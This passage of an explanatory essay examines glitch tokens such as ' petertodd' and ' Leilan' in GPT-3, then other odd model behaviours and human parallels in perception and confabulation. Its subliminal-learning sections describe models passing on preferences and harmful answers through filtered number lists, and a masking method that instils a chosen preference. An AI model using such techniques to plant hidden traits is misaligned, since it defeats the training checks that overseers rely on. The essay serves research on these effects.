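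A word can trigger a person only if they recognize it and it means something painful to them, and they then become evasive to avoid it. Reading a model's reply this way assumes that the model recognized the token and reacted to it. In the ChatGPT tests above, however, the model hardly recognized the token. Watkins also got ChatGPT to write a few of the tokens with some effort. A different prompt may have given the model more information, which would explain the result as well as the idea that Watkins overcame its resistance.

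Janus and jdp's comparison of models gives a reason to doubt the trauma theory. They treated an instruction-tuned model's answer to an anomalous token as a clue to which base model it came from, because instruction tuning contains too few examples of these tokens to change the underlying misreading much. Since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 took their misreadings of " SolidGoldMagikarp" from their base model, training with feedback can't have taught them to avoid the token. The argument doesn't apply to davinci-instruct-beta, which had no matching base model.

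But davinci, a base model that had not been trained to be helpful, also wrote cruel stories about " petertodd", so the cause of the cruelty predates that training.

### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

Watkins considered " petertodd" the most "triggering" token. It is also the hardest one for the missing-word explanation to account for, because a missing word has no character and this token seemed to have one. He studied it for months and published the results in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023). For most prompts he collected 250 replies at a temperature of 0.7. He used three GPT-3 models: davinci, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003.

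In one series he asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from a given story or tradition was most closely related to " petertodd".

| Source of characters | Most frequent answer (of 250) | Second |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71 |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort, 89 | Albus Dumbledore, 25 |
| Shakespeare | Iago, 78 | Macbeth, 20 |
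| *Doctor Who* | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55 |
| Comic books | Ultron, 53 | Galactus, 18 |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48 |

"Satan", "The Devil", "Lucifer" and "The Antichrist" together make up 45% of the Bible replies. Poems by the same model were mostly about rage, decay, tyranny and the end of the world, and fewer were about love or cryptocurrency. When Watkins had the model continue "This is the tale of petertodd and", almost a fifth of the stories involved conquering or ruling the world.

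text-davinci-003 mostly avoided the subject. Watkins placed the request for a poem in a conversation with a friendly assistant and ran it 2,000 times. Only twelve poems mentioned " petertodd", while 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", another glitch token. " Skydragon" and " Pyrrha" each appeared in about a quarter.

" Leilan" produced very different material. When Watkins had the models complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times each, the word "goddess" appeared in 93% of text-davinci-003's answers, 67% of davinci-instruct-beta's and 43% of davinci's. Motherhood came up in 66%, 58% and 32%, respectively. In davinci's animal stories, a duck that met " petertodd" might suffer eternal torture, whereas in a " Leilan" story a little girl was more likely to nurse the duck back to health. Watkins gives no counts for the duck stories, but in this comparison, at least, the two prompts differed only in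 the token.

### Traces of real names

The models may have learned a little about both names, since under-trained tokens can still have had some training. This explains a lot about " Leilan". Leilan is a dragon goddess in Puzzle & Dragons, a game with many characters named after gods. Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, where the ancient inhabitants would have worshipped the goddess Ishtar. Mesopotamia came up in 87% of text-davinci-003's answers to the archetype prompt. The game's Leilan is associated with fire, so the moon goddess in many of the poems probably comes more from archaeology than from the game. Ecstatic Integration, a later retelling, gives the same explanation.

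The models had also learned something about Peter Todd. A colleague of Watkins's concluded that GPT had been trained on the developer's website. A commenter on *′ petertodd’’s last stand* describes an automated search for prompts that would make GPT-2 continue with " petertodd". Several of the continuations were Bitcoin chat logs that included " gmaxwell" as a participant.

Watkins suggests that online hostility towards Todd may have given the token its villainous associations. That is possible, but Greg Maxwell reports similar abuse, and " gmaxwell" behaved differently. When Watkins noticed that text-davinci-003 kept connecting " petertodd" with artificial intelligence, he used " gmaxwell" and the invented name "petertogg" as controls. These are the shares of replies that mentioned AI.

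| Request | petertodd | petertogg | gmaxwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about the name | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| What do you get if you cross it with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| What if it steered human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

These figures, the most useful in the investigation, show that the wording of the requests isn't the whole explanation, and that neither a link to Bitcoin nor a glitch token is enough to produce the effect. A gap where the name should be can't account for them either. After ChatGPT answered a request about " petertodd" with a poem about itself, Watkins tried the request without the name and reports that he didn't get the same result.

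AI was a theme of " Leilan" as well as " petertodd". When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it would associate with " Leilan", 62% of the answers mentioned AI, compared with 3.2% for davinci-instruct-beta.

Maxwell suggested that OpenAI had filtered out text about the two men. Complete filtering would have left the models no text from which to learn about the names, which doesn't fit GPT-2's Bitcoin chat or text-davinci-003's association of " gmaxwell" with cryptocurrency. Partial filtering is still possible and would explain why the tokens are under-trained, but not why one of them leads models to write about villains.

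After 14 February 2023, ChatGPT's verses about " petertodd" became bland praise of the Bitcoin developer. Watkins now doubts that OpenAI patched anything that day. He thinks it switched ChatGPT to a model with the newer vocabulary, which splits the name into three ordinary tokens. If he is right, the strange material came from the original single token, since the same name in ordinary tokens produces text about the developer. The change is weak evidence against the hostility theory, because OpenAI's training may also have made ChatGPT less likely to repeat abuse.

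### Resemblance to other tokens

Another possibility is that the embedding of " petertodd" lies near those of some ordinary words, much as text-davinci-003 treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a word for distributing things. Watkins's lists of misreadings give this some support. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with" the name, it often answered as if he had asked about a tyrant or an antagonist, but also about "antitrust", "antidote", "neologism" and "enthusiast". A different question produced "neutrino", "nanometre" and "midnight". Many of these words begin with "ant" or "n", and several are harmless. The model may have picked up a vague resemblance in spelling to a group of words that included "antagonist". If it read the name as "antagonist", Satan and Sauron would be sensible answers to Watkins's questions.

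Watkins hypothesizes that GPT-3 had learned directions for at least two archetypes, the Great Mother and a mixture of Jung's Shadow and Trickster, and that the two tokens happened to point along them, though he calls the idea vague. He and Joseph Bloom had already found directions in GPT-J's embeddings that indicate properties of a token, including its first letter, which they could predict with more than 97% accuracy. Other researchers had shown that adding numbers derived from a word such as "wedding" to a model's internal activity makes it write about weddings.

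Both versions depend on where the embeddings lay, but OpenAI never published GPT-3's. A participant in the online discussion looked up the nearest neighbours of " petertodd" in GPT-J and found them innocuous. GPT-J doesn't seem to have had the same dark associations, though, so this doesn't settle the question for GPT-3.

### The prompts and the observer

Much of the most dramatic material came from prompts that Watkins had built from earlier replies. He once asked davinci to complete a sentence about what " petertodd" would be if it were an astronomical object. One reply called it a planet and described it as "a self-modifying loop". He liked the phrase and added those lines to the prompt, which then reliably produced pages of menacing text. In another case, he set up an interview with a "linguistic entity" that had surfaced inside an AI model, and he says the arrogant answers were not very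 surprising.

Watkins later built a larger dataset of interviews, more than 6,000 pages long, in which GPT-4 asked the questions and GPT-3 answered as " Leilan". The opening text described Leilan as a figure thought to embody an archetype and associated with the divine feminine, compassion and the protection of children. GPT-3 then played a compassionate goddess. When Watkins ran the same code on GPT-3.5, which had no " Leilan" token, the character was noticeably less coherent. The token may have contributed to the character, but the change of model could also explain the difference.

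The wording also affected which name text-davinci-003 substituted for " petertodd". Watkins tried 4,608 combinations of text type and phrasing. Requests for a beautiful psalm tended to produce Leilan, requests for a futuristic blurb tended to produce Skydragon, and requests for a warning to further "evil plans for world domination" tended to produce Ultron, the robot villain from Marvel comics. When he asked for a poem about an ordinary made-up name, the model wrote about that name. The glitch token seems to have left the subject open to a small group of names, and the rest of the request helped determine which one the model used.

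In *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, Watkins looked for the same contrast in three smaller models. His prompts began with phrases such as "The archetypes ' Leilan' and ' petertodd' represent, respectively", which presents both as archetypes and invites the model to contrast them. He had chatbots summarise the results, and Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found different pairs of opposites in GPT-2-small's replies. Opus concluded that " petertodd" was the ruler and " Leilan" the helper, while Sonnet linked " Leilan" with kings and established power, and " petertodd" with challenges to them.

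Finally, how the failures read depends on which replies are shown. Watkins published large files of unselected replies, which most people did not do in 2023, and his counts are better evidence than his screenshots. He also wondered whether he had fallen for pareidolia, the tendency to see things like faces in clouds. Later accounts give less space to such doubts. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* reports that the AI "consistently" portrayed Leilan as the divine feminine. That fits text-davinci-003's answers to a prompt containing the word "archetype", but fewer than half of davinci's answers to the same prompt used the word "goddess".

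### An experiment that would separate them

A commenter on *′ petertodd’’s last stand* proposed making glitch tokens on purpose by adding a new entry to an open model's vocabulary and leaving it untrained. This could be the basis of a proper test.

Researchers could add several hundred such tokens. They would leave some at their random starting values and place others close to the embedding of a word like "antagonist" or "goddess". They would train a third group on a few dozen hostile passages about an invented person, and a fourth on the same number of friendly ones. They would then test all of the tokens, along with blanks and ordinary made-up names, on the same prompts, fixed in advance. Raters would score every reply without knowing which token had been used.

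| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A missing word | Tokens left at random values behave like blanks |
| Traces of training | Hostile passages lead to villains, friendly ones don't |
| Resemblance to other tokens | Tokens placed near "antagonist" lead to villains without any training |
| Choice of prompts | Made-up names and blanks produce the same themes |
| Selection by the observer | The themes fade when raters score every reply |

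To test filtering, the researchers would also train two copies of a model from scratch, one with the passages about a particular person and one without, and compare the token for that person's name in each. Several explanations could be partly right. The output for " Leilan" seems to reflect traces combined with leading prompts. For " petertodd", a chance resemblance seems at least as likely as a grudge against a Bitcoin developer.

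The result would still be about a different model, because nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run GPT-3 since January 2024. Watkins saw only a milder contrast in GPT-2 and GPT-J, so an open model might fail to show the effect for reasons that don't apply to GPT-3.

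## Other strange outputs and their different causes

Strange replies have several causes, so a strange reply alone isn't enough to identify a glitch token. Glitch tokens typically fail because training left something unlearned. Strange replies can also come from something the model learned by accident, such as a false belief or a verbal habit, or from a rule that the company running the chatbot added outside the model. Four well-known oddities have these other causes, and two of them look a lot like glitch tokens at first.

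### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025 users found that asking ChatGPT for one could produce a long series of wrong answers and retractions. In one conversation, GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp, a horse and finally a jellyfish, and withdrew each one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes similar responses from ChatGPT, though Gemini and Meta AI simply answered that no such emoji exists.

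Theia Vogel investigated the failure with the logit lens, which scores the list of numbers at each layer as if it were the model's final output. This gives a provisional next token for every layer. According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), she found that in the late layers the model had built something that worked like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The final step compared this combination with the unembeddings of the available tokens, and the best match was some other emoji.

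Suppose, for example, that the hidden state has one number each for "sea creature", "horse-like" and "emoji", and that the layers have produced (1, 1, 2).

| Token | Unembedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

The fish and horse emoji tie for the highest score because the token that would have scored higher doesn't exist. Slightly different scores would put one ahead of the other, and Spicker reports that the wrong emoji did vary between models.

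The spiral probably occurs because the model receives the wrong emoji as input and can identify it as, say, a dragon. It is then likely to write a correction, but the next attempt fails because of the same gap. This gap is almost the reverse of a glitch token, where the vocabulary has an entry but the model has hardly learned what it means.

Models fail to produce a seahorse emoji because no such character exists, and their replies made a factual error in assuming that one did. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its vocabulary falls short. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model with a byte-based vocabulary can spell out a real emoji that has no token of its own.

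Many people also wrongly remember a seahorse emoji. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Vogel. The models may have learned the belief from people who hold it, or they may have generalised from the many other sea animals in Unicode, as people could also have done. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018. *Long time no sea* (2026) found a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Toshiba word processor, in the dragon's place in the zodiac, but few of the people who remember the emoji can have used that machine.

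Models therefore learned the false belief by accident. The persona has it too, since the assistant confidently promises the emoji and then apologises for the result. Newer models may no longer have the belief. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, all five models tested, including GPT-5.4, answered no. But Opper asked them to choose between yes, no and maybe, which is easier than producing the emoji.

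### The names that ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found they couldn't get it to say "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chat ended immediately if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt. The same thing happened with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes how ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", stopped partway, deleted the text and displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response."

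The deleted text points to a cause other than a glitch token. A language model only adds tokens, so another part of the product must have removed the words from the user's screen. "David" and "Mayer" are also both ordinary names. Still, the behavior looked a lot like what happened in 2023, when ChatGPT often opened a quotation mark and then stalled if asked to repeat a glitch token.

OpenAI confirmed this for one name, saying that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI told the *Guardian* that the name was on its block list because of a glitch. The company fixed the problem for that name within days, while other names, including Turley and Zittrain, still triggered the error. Fixing a badly trained token would probably have required changing the model or its tokenizer.

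OpenAI wouldn't explain the other names, beyond a general statement that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Reddit users suspected a connection to David Mayer de Rothschild, but no evidence supports it. When reporters tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, ChatGPT printed it normally, so a lawsuit wasn't enough to put a name on the list.

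A filter outside the model therefore caused the David Mayer error. The other names probably had the same cause, since they produced the same error. The error didn't come from the persona, because ChatGPT had started to answer the question in its usual way when the filter cut it off.

### OpenAI's goblins

The goblins, by contrast, came from training. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed several goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. "Goblin" was therefore 2.75 times as common as before, but could still have been rare.

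After the mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions for this personality asked for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness, but the passages OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins. The habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For the same tasks, OpenAI compared replies that contained the creature words with replies that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score for the Nerdy style was higher for replies with those words.

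OpenAI gave this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins became more common with that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through a feedback loop. Rewarded replies contained goblins, some of the model's replies became examples for further training, and those examples made the habit stronger. OpenAI later found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

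The parallel increase fits this explanation, but it could also have happened if something else in the training data had encouraged mentions of goblins everywhere. Training a model without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test. OpenAI doesn't report doing this or explain why the reward favoured goblins over other playful words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained*, 2026). It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

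Like the block list, the instruction comes from outside the learned weights, but it suppresses a habit that the model learned by accident. The quirk clearly belongs to the persona, since the goblins appear in its playful metaphors. Nothing suggests that the model had trouble reading or writing the word "goblin".

### A preference passed on through numbers

A model can also pick up a preference from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design:

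1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

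According to Nature Asia, the student in the original study named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. When the teacher gave harmful answers, its student began to give them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

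Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, raised the possibility in Scientific American that some reference to the trait got past the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait. That makes a hidden code in the ordinary sense unlikely, but it doesn't explain how the trait is transmitted.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1. Its output on number lists is their sum, 2, and its preference for cats is the first weight. The teacher has a stronger preference for cats, so its first weight is 2 and its output on number lists is 3. When the student trains to match that 3, both of its weights contribute equally to the error, so training raises both to 1.5. The student's preference for cats has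 therefore risen from 1 to 1.5, even though it trained only on numbers.

In a model that started from different weights, the weights that handle numbers may have little to do with cats. This would explain why the original researchers found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. In the cat experiment, though, the teacher got its preference from an instruction rather than a change in its weights, so the explanation applies only if the instruction acts like a small change in the weights.

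Starting from the same weights may help a preference transfer from teacher to student, but it isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, and the model's size and architecture. Teacher and student didn't need to share any of these for this to happen. The original theory allows for this result, because it describes only one situation in which transfer should happen.

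### Entangled tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the link between animals and numbers lies in the output layer. A model has far more tokens than numbers in each unembedding, so the unembeddings can't all point in independent directions. Anything that raises the score of one token therefore also raises the scores of some others. Nief and colleagues illustrate the idea with the tokens "owl" and "087".

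Suppose the unembedding of "owl" is (1, 0) and that of "087" is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the hidden state by (1, 0) raises the score of "owl" by 1 and that of "087" by 0.6. Moving it by (0.6, 0.8) instead raises the score of "087" by 1 and that of "owl" by 0.6. A teacher that is more likely to say "owl" would therefore also write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would become slightly more likely to say "owl".

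Other evidence suggests that the output layer isn't the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. They could switch this addition on and off at individual tokens. The training text had included a standard instruction that began "You are Qwen", and most of the effect came from the addition at the token "Qwen", in the early layers, far from the output layer. The preference for an animal had become attached to the model's own name.

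The effect was also fragile. Before training, the student named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it named them 50.4% of the time with the Qwen instruction, but only 19.9% when the instruction called the model ChatGPT and 12.9% with no instruction. These results are for one size of the LoRA addition. Very small and very large additions worked less well, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. That claim may be too broad, because the strongest original results came from models that Cloud and colleagues trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method.

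### Random numbers without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher. They replaced the teacher's numbers with whole numbers from 0 to 999, which an ordinary random-number function picked with equal probability, and then chose which of these numbers the model would learn to predict.

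First they trained a small Llama model on all the numbers and calculated how each one affected its preference. If g is the gradient of the loss for predicting a number and q is the gradient for answering "elephant" rather than another animal, then a small training step on that number changes the loss for "elephant" by about

−η g · q,

where η is the learning rate. A positive g · q means that learning the number makes "elephant" more likely. A negative one makes it less likely.

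Long and Paulo then started again from the original model and masked the 27% of numbers that counted most against elephants. The masked numbers stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. They did the same for other animals. The table shows how often the model named each animal, averaged over five training runs.

| Animal | Before training | After masking the numbers against it |
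|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Masking the numbers most favourable to elephants reduced the rate for elephants almost to zero, while masking the same share of numbers at random left it near its starting level. Not every animal worked as well. The rates for snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only about 6% to 8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed.

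The result makes Hickok's objection less likely as a general explanation, since the numbers were random and didn't come from a source that preferred elephants. But information about elephants still entered the experiment when Long and Paulo used questions about favourite animals to decide which numbers to mask.

The experiment gives the entanglement idea some support. The method works best on models whose tokenizers encode multi-digit numbers as single tokens, and the most effective numbers differ between models, even those trained the same way from different random starts. One would expect these differences if the links are accidents of a particular training run. However, when Long and Paulo ranked the numbers with the original model instead of the one they had first trained on random numbers, masking raised the elephant rate to only about 25% to 28%. If fixed links in the output layer were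 responsible, ranking with the original model should arguably have worked just as well.

Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and say they are unsure why it works. Whatever the mechanism, the student learns its preference as a side effect of training on something else. The persona then expresses that preference as it would any other. Nief and colleagues give "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's answer.

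### Which causes are non-human

Subliminal learning has the least human cause of the four, although its results look the most ordinary. Many people love cats, but not because they practised number sequences. The model acquires the preference this way because the same weights help determine both its next number and its favourite animal.

The chatbot's sudden silence at blocked names came from a company's rule about which names it could print, so it only seemed non-human. The goblins also have an ordinary explanation, since rewarding a playful phrase commonly leads to hearing it too often. But the extent to which the habit spread once the model's own replies became training material is peculiar to the model.

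The seahorse emoji is a mixed case. People also falsely believe that it exists, and the model may have learned this from them, but the spiral of wrong emojis and corrections depends on how a model writes. Someone looking for the emoji on a phone would find no seahorse and could stop there, while a model that answers directly has to output a token before it can read it back and identify it as a dragon.

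## Whether anything in human perception or speech is comparable

Before anyone can test the claim that nothing in human life is comparable to a glitch token, they have to say what a counterpart would need. A token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" has four features that a human case could share:

- Indivisible input: the model receives the string as one number, without its letters.
- Separate installation: BPE created the entry before the model began to learn.
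- No fallback: the model can't get at the letters by another route.
- Unmarked failure: the model answers fluently and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

A model can have a fallback even when its input is indivisible. If "Hello" reaches a model as a single token, the model can usually still spell it, because it learned during training which letters the token stands for. With a glitch token, the model lacks that knowledge too.

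Some replies to glitch tokens, such as "Distribute", give no hint of a problem. Others do, such as "I can't hear you" and ChatGPT's apology when a reader asked it about "龍喚士". These resemble a person saying "I didn't catch that", though they are not the replies that made glitch tokens famous.

### An unknown word or a foreign letter

An unknown word has none of the four features. Someone who has never seen "StreamerBot" can sound it out or copy it letter by letter. An English reader who sees the Japanese character "ヤ" can copy its two strokes, describe its shape or say that they don't recognise it.

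A reader reviewing an older post on LessWrong, the forum where Rumbelow and Watkins published their findings, argued that models can seem alien when they meet unusual input, since people who see an unfamiliar symbol don't typically respond by typing a hyphenated sentence about a world of madness. The reviewer considered the objection that a person can break a symbol into lines and shapes, whereas a model can't break up a token. The reviewer replied that some people born blind or deaf didn't start saying things like "You are a banana" when they later gained the missing sense.

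The objection about parts is stronger than the reviewer seems to think. For a model, the fair equivalent of a foreign word is an unfamiliar string made of familiar tokens. GPT-J copied such strings without error but failed on most glitch tokens. Spelling out a glitch token's string with other tokens also fixes most of the failures. When a model is given parts, it handles unfamiliar text much as a person would. The reviewer's argument therefore depends on whether sight gained late in life resembles an input without parts.

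### First sight

In *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (2009), Yuri Ostrovsky, Pawan Sinha and their colleagues tested three people in India who had been blind from birth, soon after they were treated. S.K. was 29 when he received glasses to make up for the missing lenses in his eyes. He had always had some very blurred vision, so the other two are purer cases. They were boys of 7 and 13 who could only perceive light before their cataract operations.

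All three could count simple shapes that lay side by side. When two squares overlapped, they counted three objects, because they took the overlap for a separate object. Shown 50 pictures of common objects, they could name only 18% to 34%. Sinha told MIT News (2009) that for such patients "it seems like the world has been broken into many different pieces". When the shapes moved, the patients' success rate rose from near zero to about 75%. After 10 to 18 months, they had also become much better at interpreting still images.

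The patients had nearly the opposite problem from a model given a glitch token, which receives a whole and can't get at its parts. They saw the parts but couldn't assemble them. Their wrong answers also made sense, since anyone who sees three separate regions will count three.

A later test in the same project is a closer comparison. Five newly sighted children and teenagers handled or looked at a simple shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time using only touch and 92% using only sight. When they felt the shape first and then had to find it by sight, they scored 58%, little better than guessing. They knew the shape by touch, but what they saw wasn't yet connected to that knowledge. The "fortawesome" token had a similar fault, since the model contained information about the icon library but the token wasn't connected to it. A critic objects that the children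 may not yet have been able to see shapes properly in three dimensions, in which case the problem was their vision, not the connection. Either way, three of them improved markedly within days or months with no training beyond ordinary life, which a model with fixed weights can't do.

The reviewer is right that newly sighted people don't babble, but their situation is too different for the comparison to settle the objection about parts. There is also little reason to expect them to babble, since they had been speaking for years and the new signals didn't replace a word in a sentence they had to continue. The reviewer cites no specific case of restored sight or hearing.

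### An eye that never saw light

Another commenter's comparison, which fits the token better, is an extra eye that faces the inside of your skull and has never been active. One day researchers shine a bright light on your skin, and the eye starts sending you signals. Like the token, the eye was installed separately from any learning about what its signals mean. Newly sighted people differ because they go on to use their eyes every day.

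An eye has many receptors, though, so even this one would send signals made of parts. The commenter then suggested that a language model is more like someone with tens of thousands of fingers, one for each word, each on its own button. This comparison removes the parts but is harder to imagine experiencing.

Nobody has such an eye, but surgeons have sent artificial signals directly into the brain. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Surgeons implanted an array of 96 electrodes in the visual part of her brain, and 88 of them made her see spots of light (phosphenes). Electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart produced separate spots. After training, she could recognise some letters, including I, L and C. The surgeons removed the array after six months.

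Electrical stimulation of the brain is the best human match for the way a glitch token enters a language model. One electrode produces one spot, and the electrode comes from outside rather than from anything the brain has learned. But people notice that the sensation is strange, and they can describe it. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, volunteers mostly see round spots, though one person described a shape "like half a matchstick at arm's length". Others reported unreal colours that seemed to come "from another world".

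The electrodes also feed a region that is already organised as a map of the visual field, whereas the extra eye would have no map to feed. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* explains that a spot appears in the same place from one session to the next, and that its place depends on where the electrode sits on this map. The woman had presumably used her map for some forty years before she lost her sight. Her electrodes are therefore more like a new token that researchers deliberately place near a familiar word than a token left at random starting values.

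### Gaps that people don't notice

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina and there are no receptors. People rarely notice it, even with one eye closed, because the brain fills the gap with whatever surrounds it, such as a pattern of stripes.

In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (2017), Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues tested whether people trust this filled-in content. Participants saw two striped patches, one on each side, and chose the one with unbroken stripes. The other might have a small inset in the middle, with stripes perpendicular to the rest. Special glasses showed each patch to only one eye, so the researchers could place the middle of a patch in that eye's blind spot. An inset there was invisible, so the patch looked unbroken.

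When an inset was visible, participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 98.8% of trials. In the critical trials, both patches looked unbroken, but one had its middle in the blind spot. The sensible choice was the other patch, since only the one in the blind spot could be hiding an inset. Participants instead leaned towards the patch in the blind spot, by about 14% across the experiments that used this task. The preference was much weaker at other positions on the same side of the visual field. When participants had to choose the patch with the inset, their preference reversed. They evidently took the filled-in stripes for a better example of unbroken stripes than the ones they had actually seen.

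One possible explanation, which Ehinger and colleagues call speculative, is that the brain predicts what should be in the gap and no incoming signal contradicts the prediction. They had also found, in earlier recordings of brain activity, that the brain keeps some information about how unreliable filled-in content is, but the participants' choices didn't use it.

Healthy people don't notice when their vision fails at the blind spot, which resembles the way ChatGPT turned "2+5=ertodd" into "2+5=7". But a blind spot sends no signal, whereas a glitch token gives the model a signal it hasn't learned to use. Outside the laboratory, people can also easily compensate by opening the other eye or moving the one they are using.

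Whether people trust what they fill in seems to depend on the kind of gap. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* also reports overconfidence in dim light, when the centre of vision has no working receptors. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, as its title indicates, found low confidence when part of an object is hidden. People can usually see that something is blocking their view, but not that receptors are missing.

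### Confident answers after brain damage

Confabulation, in which people give false accounts without meaning to deceive, happens in speech and is closer to what the models did than filling-in, which happens in perception.

Some of the clearest examples come from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a well-known experiment with one of these patients. Researchers showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which handles speech and controls the right hand, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. When they asked him to choose a matching card, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

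The speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow scene, so it had no way to tell why the left hand had picked the shovel. When asked about his choices, the patient began "Oh, that's simple". *Creative brains* reports that instead of saying "I don't know", he explained that the shovel was for cleaning the chicken coop. This was wrong, but it was a reasonable guess from the information the speaking hemisphere had. If the missing-word explanation is right, "You're a jerk" is also a guess, based on the part of the request the model could read.

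But the result depends on the question. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* reports that when a picture reaches only the right hemisphere and researchers ask split-brain patients what they saw, the patients say they saw nothing. *Split-Brain* describes the same apparent ignorance in tests of vision and touch. In one test, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" had appeared on his left, and his comments showed no insight into why. "Please repeat this string" is more like "What did you see?" than "Why did you choose the shovel?", so the closer comparison is with the patients who say they saw nothing. They resemble the model that replied "I can't hear you" more than the one that replied "distribute".

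Patients with Anton syndrome have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see, and they give wrong answers about what is in front of them. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman whose strokes had damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain. She walked into objects but maintained that she could see. When asked about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. At meals she felt for her cutlery and accepted help with eating, while still denying any problem with her sight. She had mild dementia, but the doctors didn't think it accounted for her denial. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, a 61-year-old man who said he could see but described objects wrongly and recognised them only by touch.

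*Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes*, by Maddula and colleagues, lists several theories of why these patients deny their blindness, but notes that nobody knows for certain. In one, which goes back to Anton, the damage disconnects the visual areas from the speech areas, which often make up a response when they receive no input. In another, the speech areas describe false signals from a different visual pathway. In a third, whatever normally monitors visual signals has broken down. The first two theories correspond roughly to two explanations of the models' replies, that the glitch token gives the model no usable information and that its embedding happens to resemble another word's.

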